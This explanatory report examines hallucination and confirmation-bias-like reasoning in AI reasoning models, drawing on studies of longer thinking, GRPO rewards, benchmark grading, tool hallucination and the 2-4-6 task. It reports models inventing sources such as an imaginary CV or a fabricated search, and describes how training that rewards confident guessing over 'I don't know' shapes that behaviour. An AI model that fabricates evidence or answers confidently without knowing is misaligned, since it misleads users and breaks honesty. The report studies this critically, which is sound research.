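# Reducing confirmation bias and hallucination in AI reasoning models

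## What reasoning models are and why they guess

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of working text, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. These models do very well in mathematics and programming. Like earlier language models, though, they still hallucinate on plain factual questions, meaning they present false statements as fact. The chain of thought can make this worse, because a model sometimes settles on a wrong answer early and fills the rest of the chain with support for it, some of it invented.

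In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) print one such chain in full. They asked gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The prompt told the model to answer only if it was sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". The correct year is 1993.

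Zhao and colleagues ran the question at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks. At high effort, the model considers 2008 and 2004, then writes that AAAI recognized Mylopoulos "maybe in 2005". It next writes that it remembers reading an announcement of the 2005 award. It also cites his CV, which "maybe lists" the fellowship under that year, and the list of Fellows on AAAI's website, where his name supposedly appears under 2005. It had no access to a CV, a website or a list. Several times it notes that it is not certain, but each time it returns to 2005. It ends "fairly sure" and answers 2005.

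The chain also contains a less obvious mistake, an early claim that AAAI began naming Fellows in 2001. This false claim rules out the correct answer, 1993, and nothing later in the chain corrects it. At low effort, the same model went back and forth between 2011, 2012 and 2014 for a few lines, then answered "I don't know". Neither run came close to 1993, so the only effect of the longer reasoning was to replace "I don't know" with a confident wrong answer.

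Psychologists use the term confirmation bias for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that support what one already believes. Zhao and colleagues report only patterns "consistent with" it. Applied to a model, "bias" means that once a tentative answer appears in the chain, the text that follows tends to support it and seldom tests it. The word describes this behaviour and does not assume that the model has a human-like mind or wants to be right. Early commitment means settling on an answer, or on a decisive assumption, well before the chain ends. The claim about 2001 and the year 2005 are both early commitments.

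*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites an analysis which found that when models re-examined their work, they mostly confirmed their first answer and rarely changed it. The survey also cites researchers who think this re-examination keeps the reasoning from collapsing, so the value of self-checking is not settled.

### How training makes a reasoning model

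Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The resulting model, called a base model, writes fluently and has learned many facts.

The next stage is supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate finished chains of thought. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose recipe *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats as the reference for the field. DeepSeek needed only thousands of examples for this stage. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company took drafts from an earlier reasoning model and had another model clean them up. It preferred chains in which the model first works out what the problem requires, then reflects and verifies. A model can learn from such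 examples to write phrases like "let's double-check" without learning to check its work. The Mylopoulos chain, which comes from another company's model, is full of that phrase.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. DeepSeek used fixed rules to check answers in its reasoning training, with small additions for format and consistent language, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey. It avoided using a second neural network as a judge, because a model under heavy training can learn to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem. DeepSeek then trained the model on about 800,000 more supervised examples and ran a last round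 of reinforcement learning for general use.

The algorithm that turns scores into training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of responses, and each response receives an "advantage". *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else:

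advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one, within limits on how far one update may move the model. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a response counts only in comparison with others to the same question. If two of eight responses are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

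Now suppose the question asks for a date the model never learned. Of eight responses, four guess wrongly, three decline to answer, and one hits the right date by luck. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65. The other seven get −0.38 each, whether they fabricated a date or honestly said "I don't know". *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, under an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so an imaginary CV in the lucky response would also get +2.65.

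This follows from the arithmetic, but researchers dispute how strongly it shows in finished models. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucinations, even after training on supervised examples. In another study they cite, supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucinations, while either stage alone tended to add some.

### Why guessing pays

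Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the habit to two sources, pretraining and grading.

Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining starts from the idea that producing valid statements is harder than recognizing them. They consider a test in which half the statements are valid, half are random errors, and the task is to sort them. Any base model can be used as a sorter, according to whether it gives each statement a high or low probability. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on this test. (The exact bound subtracts two terms that are small in the cases of interest: the ratio of valid to erroneous statements, and a measure of miscalibration.) Spelling follows patterns, so sorting good spelling from bad is easy and base models seldom misspell. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's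 birthday is missing from the training data, the model can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. For arbitrary facts like these, the bound depends on how many appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts do, one should expect the base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if all the data is true.

The bound constrains well-calibrated models, whose confidence matches their accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, but later training can undo it. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of its model GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

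Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a table, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Any model can abstain, or decline to answer, at any time. The second half of the argument is about why models rarely do.

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* points on average. Abstaining earns 0, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, gives the example of a model guessing someone's birthday. "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, and over thousands of questions the model that guesses scores higher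 than a more careful one.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented parts.

A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 with an experiment on how such grading affects the scores of models that use a safeguard against wrong answers. Four commercial models answered the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This reduced wrong answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 from 44% to 14% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, because the safeguard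 discarded some of them. Most users would probably accept that trade, but the safer version ranks lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy. The other three models showed the same pattern. When each wrong answer lost a point, the safer version scored higher for all four models. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above a stated level.

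OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not cause hallucinations directly. They influence the people who choose data, methods and models with the scores in mind. For reasoning models the link is more direct, because a plain outcome reward applies the benchmark's 1-or-0 scoring during training itself. Vempala (2025), who co-wrote the paper, made this connection in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, saying that training after the pretraining stage penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

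In the Mylopoulos chain, at least, this argument explains why the model answered but not why it built up false certainty first. A model that wrote "no idea, but 2005 is worth a try" and then answered 2005 would have scored just as well. Training doesn't eliminate invented support because every token gets the same reward, but why a model produces that support in the first place still needs explaining.

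### Two hallucination rates

On question benchmarks, a hallucination is a wrong answer given where the model could have abstained. Researchers calculate the hallucination rate in two ways, which can give very different results. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 30% if researchers divide the wrong answers by all 100 questions, but 50% if they divide by the 60 it got wrong or declined.

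The table sets this example beside figures that OpenAI published for two of its own models on SimpleQA.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 99% |

By accuracy alone o4-mini is the slightly better model. Either hallucination rate exposes it as a model that almost never declines.

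Dividing wrong answers by all questions shows how often a user will meet a false answer. Dividing them by the questions not answered correctly shows how often the model answers wrongly instead of declining when it lacks the right answer. This second rate can be high even for an accurate model. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong and 1 declined has a rate of 90%, though it is wrong on only 9% of all questions. The blog Live in the Future confuses the two rates. It lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions, and divides 86 by 57 to report 1.51 confident errors for every correct answer. But the two percentages add up to more than 100%, so the 86% must refer to the 43% of questions that the model did not get right. Wrong answers therefore made up about 37% of all questions, or roughly 0.65 for every correct one.

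### Better reasoning or fewer answers

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models, measuring the hallucination rate as a share of all questions. Longer thinking did not reliably lower the rate and raised it in several models. They proposed no remedy for the pattern in the Mylopoulos chain, and left to future research how to control it and why more thinking changes a model's readiness to answer.

A remedy could change how the model reasons or when it answers. In the Mylopoulos case, a model that reasoned differently would treat 2005 as one candidate among several, look for reasons against it, and perhaps go back to the claim that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001. If the remedy changed only when the model answers, the chain might run exactly as before, including the imaginary CV, but the model would decline to answer because its confidence has been unreliable on similar questions.

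Benchmark scores only partly separate the two. If all 30 wrong answers in the example of 100 questions become abstentions, both hallucination rates drop to zero while accuracy stays at 40%. A different rule for when to answer can produce that result even if the reasoning is no better. If 10 of the wrong answers become right, accuracy rises to 50%, which more frequent abstention cannot explain. The model can correct an answer this way only if it has learned the fact or can work it out from others. If the year 1993 left no trace in training, a change to the reasoning can at most produce a well-founded "I don't know" without outside help.

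## Longer thinking on factual questions: a study of 14 models

The Mylopoulos chain comes from one run of one model. To see what longer thinking does more generally, Zhao and colleagues asked 14 reasoning models from 2025 factual questions and varied how long each model thought before answering. The models had no search engine or other tools, so they could use only what they had learned in training.

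The researchers took questions from three benchmarks. They drew 800 at random from SimpleQA, which tests recall of single facts that are hard to remember, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They took 600 from FACTS Parametric, which covers things that many people want to know. Some of these questions read like search queries ("highest hockey stadium in india"). They also used all 824 questions in FRAMES, which often require a model to combine several facts. For example, naming the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Picasso died requires knowing both the year and the band's discography.

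Developers offer different controls over thinking time, so the researchers lengthened it in three ways. Five OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini and gpt-oss-20b) and xAI's Grok-3 mini have a setting for reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accept a thinking budget, which is a target number of tokens. The other five are open models: three R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. For these the researchers used budget forcing. Whenever a model would have ended its chain of thought, they appended the word "Wait" so that it continued, up to 12 times per question.

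The researchers gave most models the prompt from the Mylopoulos example, with its instruction to answer only when sure. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions under that prompt, so the researchers left out the invitation to abstain for these two. Because the prompts differed, it is risky to compare error levels between models, but still fair to compare a model with itself at different thinking lengths.

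Another language model, gpt-4o-mini, checked each response against a reference answer and labelled it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers compared 300 of these labels with human judgments and found two disagreements.

### More thinking mostly changed how often models answered

Longer reasoning barely changed accuracy. At high effort, o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort but got about as many questions right on every benchmark. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 percentage points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but did not improve further at high effort, although their reasoning chains more than doubled in length.

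The Gemini models did gain from longer thinking, because their smallest budgets had cut off their reasoning before it was finished. One FRAMES question asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out only the new birth year, 1958, and incorrectly answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

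The share of wrong answers changed much more. As GPT-5 mini's average reasoning chain on SimpleQA grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens, its wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points, from about 41% of all questions to over 55%. The increase was 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5.

Two models, however, gave fewer wrong answers when they thought longer. Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's rate fell by more than 12 points on SimpleQA and by about 8 on each of the other two benchmarks, but it still gave more wrong answers than comparable open models such as Qwen3-8B.

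To find out where these changes came from, Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions that a model got wrong at one thinking length but not at the other. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of the new wrong answers at high effort were to questions the model had declined to answer at low effort, and the other 5% were to questions it had answered correctly.

When hallucination rates fell with longer thinking, it was mostly because the models declined questions they had previously answered wrongly. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini stopped answering wrongly, it declined 93.1% and answered the rest correctly. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined 88.8% of such questions.

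An abstention at low effort may not reflect good judgment, either. One SimpleQA question asks for the amount of Jeffrey Epstein's bond at a Florida jail in July 2006, which was $3,000. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash was still planning how to find the figure when its thinking ended, and it answered "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it made up a search. According to the summary of its thinking, CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents all gave the figure as $2 million, and the model gave that as its answer.

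The hallucination rate, as a share of all questions, is the share of questions the model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are wrong. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions and half of its answers are wrong, its hallucination rate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. If longer thinking makes it answer 80 and half are still wrong, the rate doubles to 40%, although its answers are as reliable as before.

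The researchers also compared models that did little or no thinking with the same models using a few hundred tokens of it, and these results can be split in the same way. The table shows three of these models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Thinking | Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 44.6% | 54.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 | short | 56.3% | 26.5% | 14.9% |
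| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 41.7% | 69.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | short | 70.5% | 68.2% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 80.9% | 95.3% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | short | 33.3% | 90.1% | 30.0% |

GPT-5 answered more questions and halved its error rate per answer, raising its accuracy from 20.1% to 41.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got more questions right, but only because it answered far more of them; its answers were hardly more reliable. Qwen3-8B still got nine in ten of its answers wrong, and its accuracy slipped from 3.8% to 3.3%. It shows the most progress in the last column only because it gave fewer answers.

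Some thinking can therefore be worthwhile, even on factual questions. The disappointing results came when models that already think were made to think for longer.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than either. Qwen3-8B answered about 30% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly when the prompt included an invitation to abstain, and more than 90% when it did not. Longer thinking did not reduce the errors under the prompt without the invitation either.

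Zhao and colleagues also tried spending the extra computation on several separate chains. They had five models answer each question up to 15 times and took the majority answer. This reduced wrong answers in all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but accuracy hardly changed for most of them because they mainly abstained on the questions they had previously got wrong. On SimpleQA, about 74% of the errors that GPT-5 mini avoided became abstentions, as did about 97% of Qwen3-8B's. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, with two thirds of its avoided errors on FACTS Parametric becoming right answers.

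### The evidence for confirmation bias is thin

Zhao and colleagues' counts of declined and answered questions are solid, but their account of what happens inside the reasoning chains is much less certain because it relies on reading the output of one small model, gpt-oss-20b.

Besides the Mylopoulos chain, the paper includes a reasoning chain for a FRAMES question, which asks for the main villain of a game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* by the same developer. *Wonderlands* came out in 2022, so the earlier game is *Borderlands 2* (2012) and the villain is Handsome Jack. At both low and high effort, the model uses the wrong release year for *Wonderlands*, 2024. At low effort, it fails to sort out the developer's titles and declines to answer.

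At high effort, the model settles on a game from 2014 and concludes that the villain is an alien ship called "The Ark". It supports this with passages supposedly from Wikipedia and a fan wiki. Late in the chain, it writes that *Borderlands 2* came out in 2012, ten years before a possible 2022 release. It then writes "But 2022 is not 10 years prior" and returns to The Ark. This chain illustrates confirmation bias better than the Mylopoulos chain does, because the model wrote down the right solution and then dismissed it.

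The researchers also measured where in the chain the wrong final answer first appears. On SimpleQA, the average position moved from 45.7% of the way through at low effort to 17.2% at high effort, and on FRAMES from 68.2% to 26.3%. The wrong answer also recurred more often in the longer chains.

These positions are relative to the length of the chain, so the lower percentage at high effort doesn't show that the model committed to its answer earlier. On SimpleQA, the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long. For example, 45.7% of the way through a 100-token chain is about token 46, while 17.2% of the way through an 800-token chain is about token 138. The wrong answer probably appeared later in the high-effort chains, and most of the added text came after it. That text might be a long defence of the answer, or the model might just have kept writing after it had finished. The measurements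 also cover only wrong answers, and a model that recalls a correct date at once and then writes a thousand tokens checking it would produce the same pattern.

Repetition is also weak evidence because a model can repeat an error without relying on it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li et al., 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, counts an error as reused only if a later claim depends on it, and notes that neither length nor repetition establishes this. Testing for dependence would require altering the chain. For example, an experimenter could replace the first "2005" in the Mylopoulos chain with "2008" and let the model continue. If the model then claimed to remember a CV that listed 2008, the early guess would be causing the invented support. If it returned to 2005, the model probably already leaned towards that year, and the first mention only reflected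 that leaning.

Zhao and colleagues did not run a test of this kind. The reasoning chains in their paper make confirmation bias a plausible explanation, and the bias is worth trying to reduce, but the chains don't show how common it is or how many wrong answers it causes.

### Thinking cannot supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues offer a firmer explanation for why accuracy stayed flat. They consider facts that follow no pattern, like the birthdays in the argument about pretraining. Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training data and all 365 dates are equally likely.

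The argument uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit halves the number of equally likely candidates, so picking out one date from 365 takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits.

The true birthday can influence the final answer only along this route:

true birthday → trained model → text the model writes while thinking → final answer

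Each stage draws only on the one before it, apart from random choices unrelated to the birthday. Information about the birthday therefore can't increase from one stage to the next, a result known as the data-processing inequality. So the final answer contains no more information about the birthday than the thinking text, and the thinking text contains no more than the trained model. This is true however many tokens the model writes. It is also true of budget forcing and majority votes, since they too draw only on the model.

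Fano's inequality turns this limit on information into a limit on accuracy. With *m* equally likely candidates and *I* bits of information about the answer in the model:

probability of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) ÷ log₂ *m*

For the unknown birthday, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, which gives 1 − 1 ÷ 8.5, or about 88%. At least 88% of the time, the model will fail to give the right date, however long it thinks.

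The true error rate is higher than this bound. A blind guess among 365 dates is wrong 99.7% of the time, and no method can do better without information about the date. Fano's inequality is a general-purpose bound, and it is loose here. If the model had learned only the month, which is worth about 3.6 bits, the bound would drop to 46%, but a guess within the right month would still be wrong about 97% of the time. The inequality is useful for showing that thinking can't make up for the missing information, but much less useful for predicting the model's score.

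The bound alone also doesn't give a minimum hallucination rate, because it counts "I don't know" as a failure too. Calculating that minimum requires the answer rate. If the model can be right on at most 12% of such birthdays, every answer beyond that 12% must be wrong. A model that answers every question is therefore wrong on at least 88% of them. One that answers half is wrong on at least 38% of all questions, and the bound allows one that answers a tenth to make no errors. So if longer thinking makes a model answer more of these questions, the minimum share of wrong answers rises once the answer rate passes 12%. The evidence that longer thinking makes models answer more comes from the experiments, not the theory.

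Real questions rarely fit this case exactly. Often some answers are much more likely than others, and a model can do well by giving the most common one. In other cases the model has the information but needs computation to extract it, as with Diana and the prime minister, where the model had the dates but needed room to do the calculation. Zhao and colleagues call this second kind of question compute-limited, and questions where the model lacks the fact information-limited. They do not estimate how many benchmark questions belong to each group, so the bound explains the flat accuracy only to the extent that the models lack the facts behind the questions they get wrong. For the Mylopoulos question, nobody has checked whether gpt-oss-20b contains any information pointing to 1993.

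### Search gives the model something to reason about

The bound applies only when the model has no outside information. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with access to outside information on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that involves identifying obscure facts from several clues. In one question, the model must name an animated film from the 1980s from two clues: a 2023 article analysed the film's allegorical theme, and the article's author shares a name with the winner of a certain architecture medal.

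With a search tool, longer thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and reduced wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0% of all questions. Without the tool, using almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not change accuracy and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

Here longer thinking clearly improved the answers themselves. With search, the model answered slightly more questions, up from 57.8% to 61.0%, and the error rate among its answers fell from 29% to 13%. If it had only become more cautious, it would have answered fewer questions and would not have got more of them right.

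Search works because the results can contain information that the model lacks. The bound now depends on what the model and the searchable documents contain together, and longer thinking gives the model time to run more searches and make better use of the results. Real documents can also contradict a guess that an imagined document would easily confirm. gpt-oss-20b imagined a list of Fellows that confirmed its guess of 2005, but the actual list would have given 1993.

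The test covers only one model, GPT-5 mini, and one benchmark, and the model still answered 8% of the questions wrong even with search and long thinking. The test also doesn't show whether search changes how the model reasons. It may still settle on a candidate answer early and look for support, but find contrary evidence more often. When no document contains the answer, or the search fails to find it, the model has to rely on its memory.

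### Does reasoning itself cause hallucination?

Tools also make possible a new kind of error called tool hallucination, in which a model calls a tool that doesn't exist or misuses one unrelated to the task. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) argue that models do this more as they get better at reasoning.

The researchers collected 296 tools and wrote requests that only the matching tool could fulfil, such as asking for the current time in a particular town, then withheld that tool. In one version of the test, the model has no tools. In the other, it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response is to state that the request can't be met. A language model acting as judge flagged responses in which the tested model invented or misused a tool.

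Yin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model without special reasoning training, hallucinated on 34.8% of the requests when it had no tools. After they used GRPO to train it to reason about tool use, the rate rose to 90.2%. Training on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that involve no tools, also raised the rate. Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, had the same effect, and the version of the Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated on 74.3% of the requests.

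Their most informative experiment separates the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning. They trained the same starting model twice with the same data, reward and settings, but required only one version to write out its reasoning before calling a tool. The version that called tools directly hallucinated on 41.4% of the requests without tools, while the version that reasoned first hallucinated on 90.2%. The reasoning training hardly changed the model's general ability to follow instructions, so a broad decline in that ability doesn't explain the difference.

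Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is most closely associated with the increase. But the version that reasoned first also learned its task much better, and may simply have acquired a stronger habit of calling tools. It scored 0.45 on ordinary tool problems, against 0.28 for the other version and 0.22 before training. Comparing the two versions at points in training where their scores matched would help to tell these explanations apart.

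They then tried two remedies on the model with the 90.2% rate. Explicitly instructing it not to use any tool that wasn't provided lowered the rate only to 87.5%. The other remedy was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The preferred response was to acknowledge a missing tool but to use an available one, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. This training reduced the rate to 55.8%, still well above the original model's 34.8%, and the score on ordinary tool problems fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

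Yin and colleagues tested two remedies on one small model, which can't establish their claim that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". They name several approaches they did not try, including feedback on individual reasoning steps.

Yu and colleagues searched the literature for proof of such a trade-off. To qualify, a study had to change one specified thing and show that reasoning ability rose while factual reliability fell, both by more than a margin fixed in advance. Experiments on thinking time had to keep the model and all other settings the same, and experiments on training had to start from a common base model. Both kinds had to use the same test questions and graders, and a longer chain of thought did not count as better reasoning. None of the 58 sources they reviewed met this standard, even when they dropped the requirements for margins and for reporting uncertainty.

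Many of the candidate studies compare finished systems that differ in several ways. One covers 12 pairs of models whose data, rewards and training methods all differed, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning. In many of their comparisons, Zhao and colleagues kept the model and the questions fixed and varied the amount of thinking, but they didn't separately measure whether the reasoning got better.

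The paired training runs in *The Reasoning Trap* come closer to the standard than most, since they start from the same model and change one thing. But the models got worse at handling missing tools, so Yu and colleagues treat the work as evidence about failures of action. It doesn't show whether the same training would make a model state more false facts. The absence of a qualifying study also doesn't show that reasoning is harmless.

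However, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of their comparisons. They tested 11 models on seven medical tasks in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. With chain-of-thought prompting, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%.

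Kim and colleagues also attributed more than 64% of the hallucinations they identified to faulty reasoning and a smaller share to missing knowledge. A review of the medical literature, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, advises caution about this figure because it comes from one study and one dataset. If the figure is roughly right, most of these errors were compute-limited, the kind that a chain of thought should be able to fix.

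These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compare different things. Kim and colleagues compared asking a question alone with also asking the model to reason. Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison by switching thinking on, and they also found large gains for some models, including GPT-5. Their negative result came from adding more thinking to models that already think. Yin and colleagues mostly compared models before and after training. When they only switched thinking on in finished Qwen3 models, hallucination rose by 1 to 4 points in the test without tools. When an irrelevant tool was available, it rose by 4 points in the larger model and 21 in the smaller one.

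The studies also differ in whether the model could reach a right answer. Several of the medical tasks present a proposed answer or a list of options, so a model can use reasoning to reject a bad one. On many SimpleQA questions, a model that never learned the fact has nothing to reason from. In the tool test, no request can be fulfilled, so every attempt counts as a hallucination and the rate measures only how readily the model acts. Better reasoning can lower that rate only by leading the model to recognize that it should decline, and training that rewards only completed tasks does little to teach this. Yu and colleagues cite other work suggesting that reasoning training can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

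## Prompting a model to test its own hypothesis: the 2-4-6 task

The chains of thought about John Mylopoulos and The Ark look like confirmation bias, but bias is hard to count in free-form text. Psychologists have long studied it with a game in which every attempt to check a guess is visible. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models play this game, then tried to reduce the bias with two prompts that psychologists had devised for people.

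The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the 2-4-6 task in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). He told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a simple rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each proposal, they learned whether it fit the rule.

Suppose a player first guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two". She tries 8-10-12, 20-22-24 and 100-102-104, hears yes each time, and announces her rule, which is wrong. Now she tries 1-2-3, which breaks her guess, and is surprised to hear yes again. She guesses that the numbers only have to go up in equal steps. She tries 3-10-50, which breaks that guess too, and the answer is still yes. Next she guesses that the numbers only have to increase. She tries 6-4-2, hears no, and keeps the guess, which is correct.

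Her first three tests all fit her first guess, and any numbers that fit that guess also fit the real rule, so these tests could not have exposed her mistake. Wason measured this habit by dividing the number of tests that don't fit the player's current guess by the number that do. Her ratio was 0 when she announced the wrong rule and 1 by the end of the game, with three tests of each kind.

Of Wason's 29 participants, 21 eventually found the rule. According to Jhaveri and colleagues' summary of his results, the six whose first announcement was right had an average ratio of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong.

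However, a low ratio does not always mean a bad strategy. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that much of what psychologists called confirmation bias is better described as a "positive test strategy", a tendency to try cases that fit the current guess. Such a test can refute the guess if the true rule is narrower than the guess. If the rule is "increasing even numbers" and the player guesses "increasing numbers", then 1-2-3 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes it. The player would learn nothing from 6-4-2, because it breaks both the guess and the rule.

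The ratio is therefore a fair measure of bias only when the hidden rules are broader than the guesses players tend to make. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), another set of rule-discovery games for language models, uses broad rules of this kind. The share of fitting tests strongly predicted failure there, but that is almost inevitable in games where fitting tests can rarely refute a guess. Jhaveri and colleagues also chose mostly broad rules, but one of the exceptions is that all three numbers end in 1. A model that guesses "all odd" can refute its guess by testing 3-5-7, and the ratio counts this useful test as a sign of bias.

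### How language models play

In Jhaveri and colleagues' version, each opening triple fits four different rules. For example, the numbers in 79-43-31 are all prime, include at least one prime, never increase and are all positive. Each of the four rules is the hidden rule in one game, so the 20 opening triples make 80 test games.

In every round, the model states its guess, proposes a triple and learns whether the triple fits the hidden rule, but not whether the guess is right. A game lasts 45 rounds, and the model succeeds if any of its guesses is right. To calculate the ratio, the researchers had another language model turn each guess into a short program that checks whether the next triple fits the guess.

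They tested eight models in eleven settings, because they ran three Qwen3 models both with and without thinking. In all eleven settings, the models proposed more tests that fit their hypothesis than tests that contradicted it. Success rates under the plain instructions ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Overall, settings with a higher ratio also had more success. But thinking raised success without making the models look for counterexamples more often. With thinking, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games, up from 33%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. This means the share of its tests that contradicted its guess fell from about one in three to about one in eight. The two smaller Qwen3 models also had more success and a lower ratio with thinking. Thinking may have helped the models draw better conclusions from the answers they got.

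### Two prompts from psychology

The first prompt, Think-in-Opposites, comes from *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023). In that study, people who had a short training session discovered Wason's rule more often and more quickly. Untrained participants were less likely to try descending numbers, and those who did tried them later. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025), a simple prompt nearly doubled the success rate, although participants didn't test more triples.

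In the version for language models, the model is told to pick one feature of the example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature, and test it. For example, a player who notices that 2, 4 and 6 are all even would try odd numbers next. The feature probably doesn't matter if the new triple still fits the rule, but it may be crucial if the triple doesn't.

The second prompt, Dual-Goal, is based on a study by psychologists Maggie Gale and Linden Ball. Triples that fit the hidden rule are called DAX, all others are called MED, and the model has to find a rule for each. The feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no, which gives the same information but changes what counts as confirmation. A triple that breaks the model's DAX rule is an example of its MED rule, so even a model that only tries to confirm its guesses has a reason to propose such a triple.

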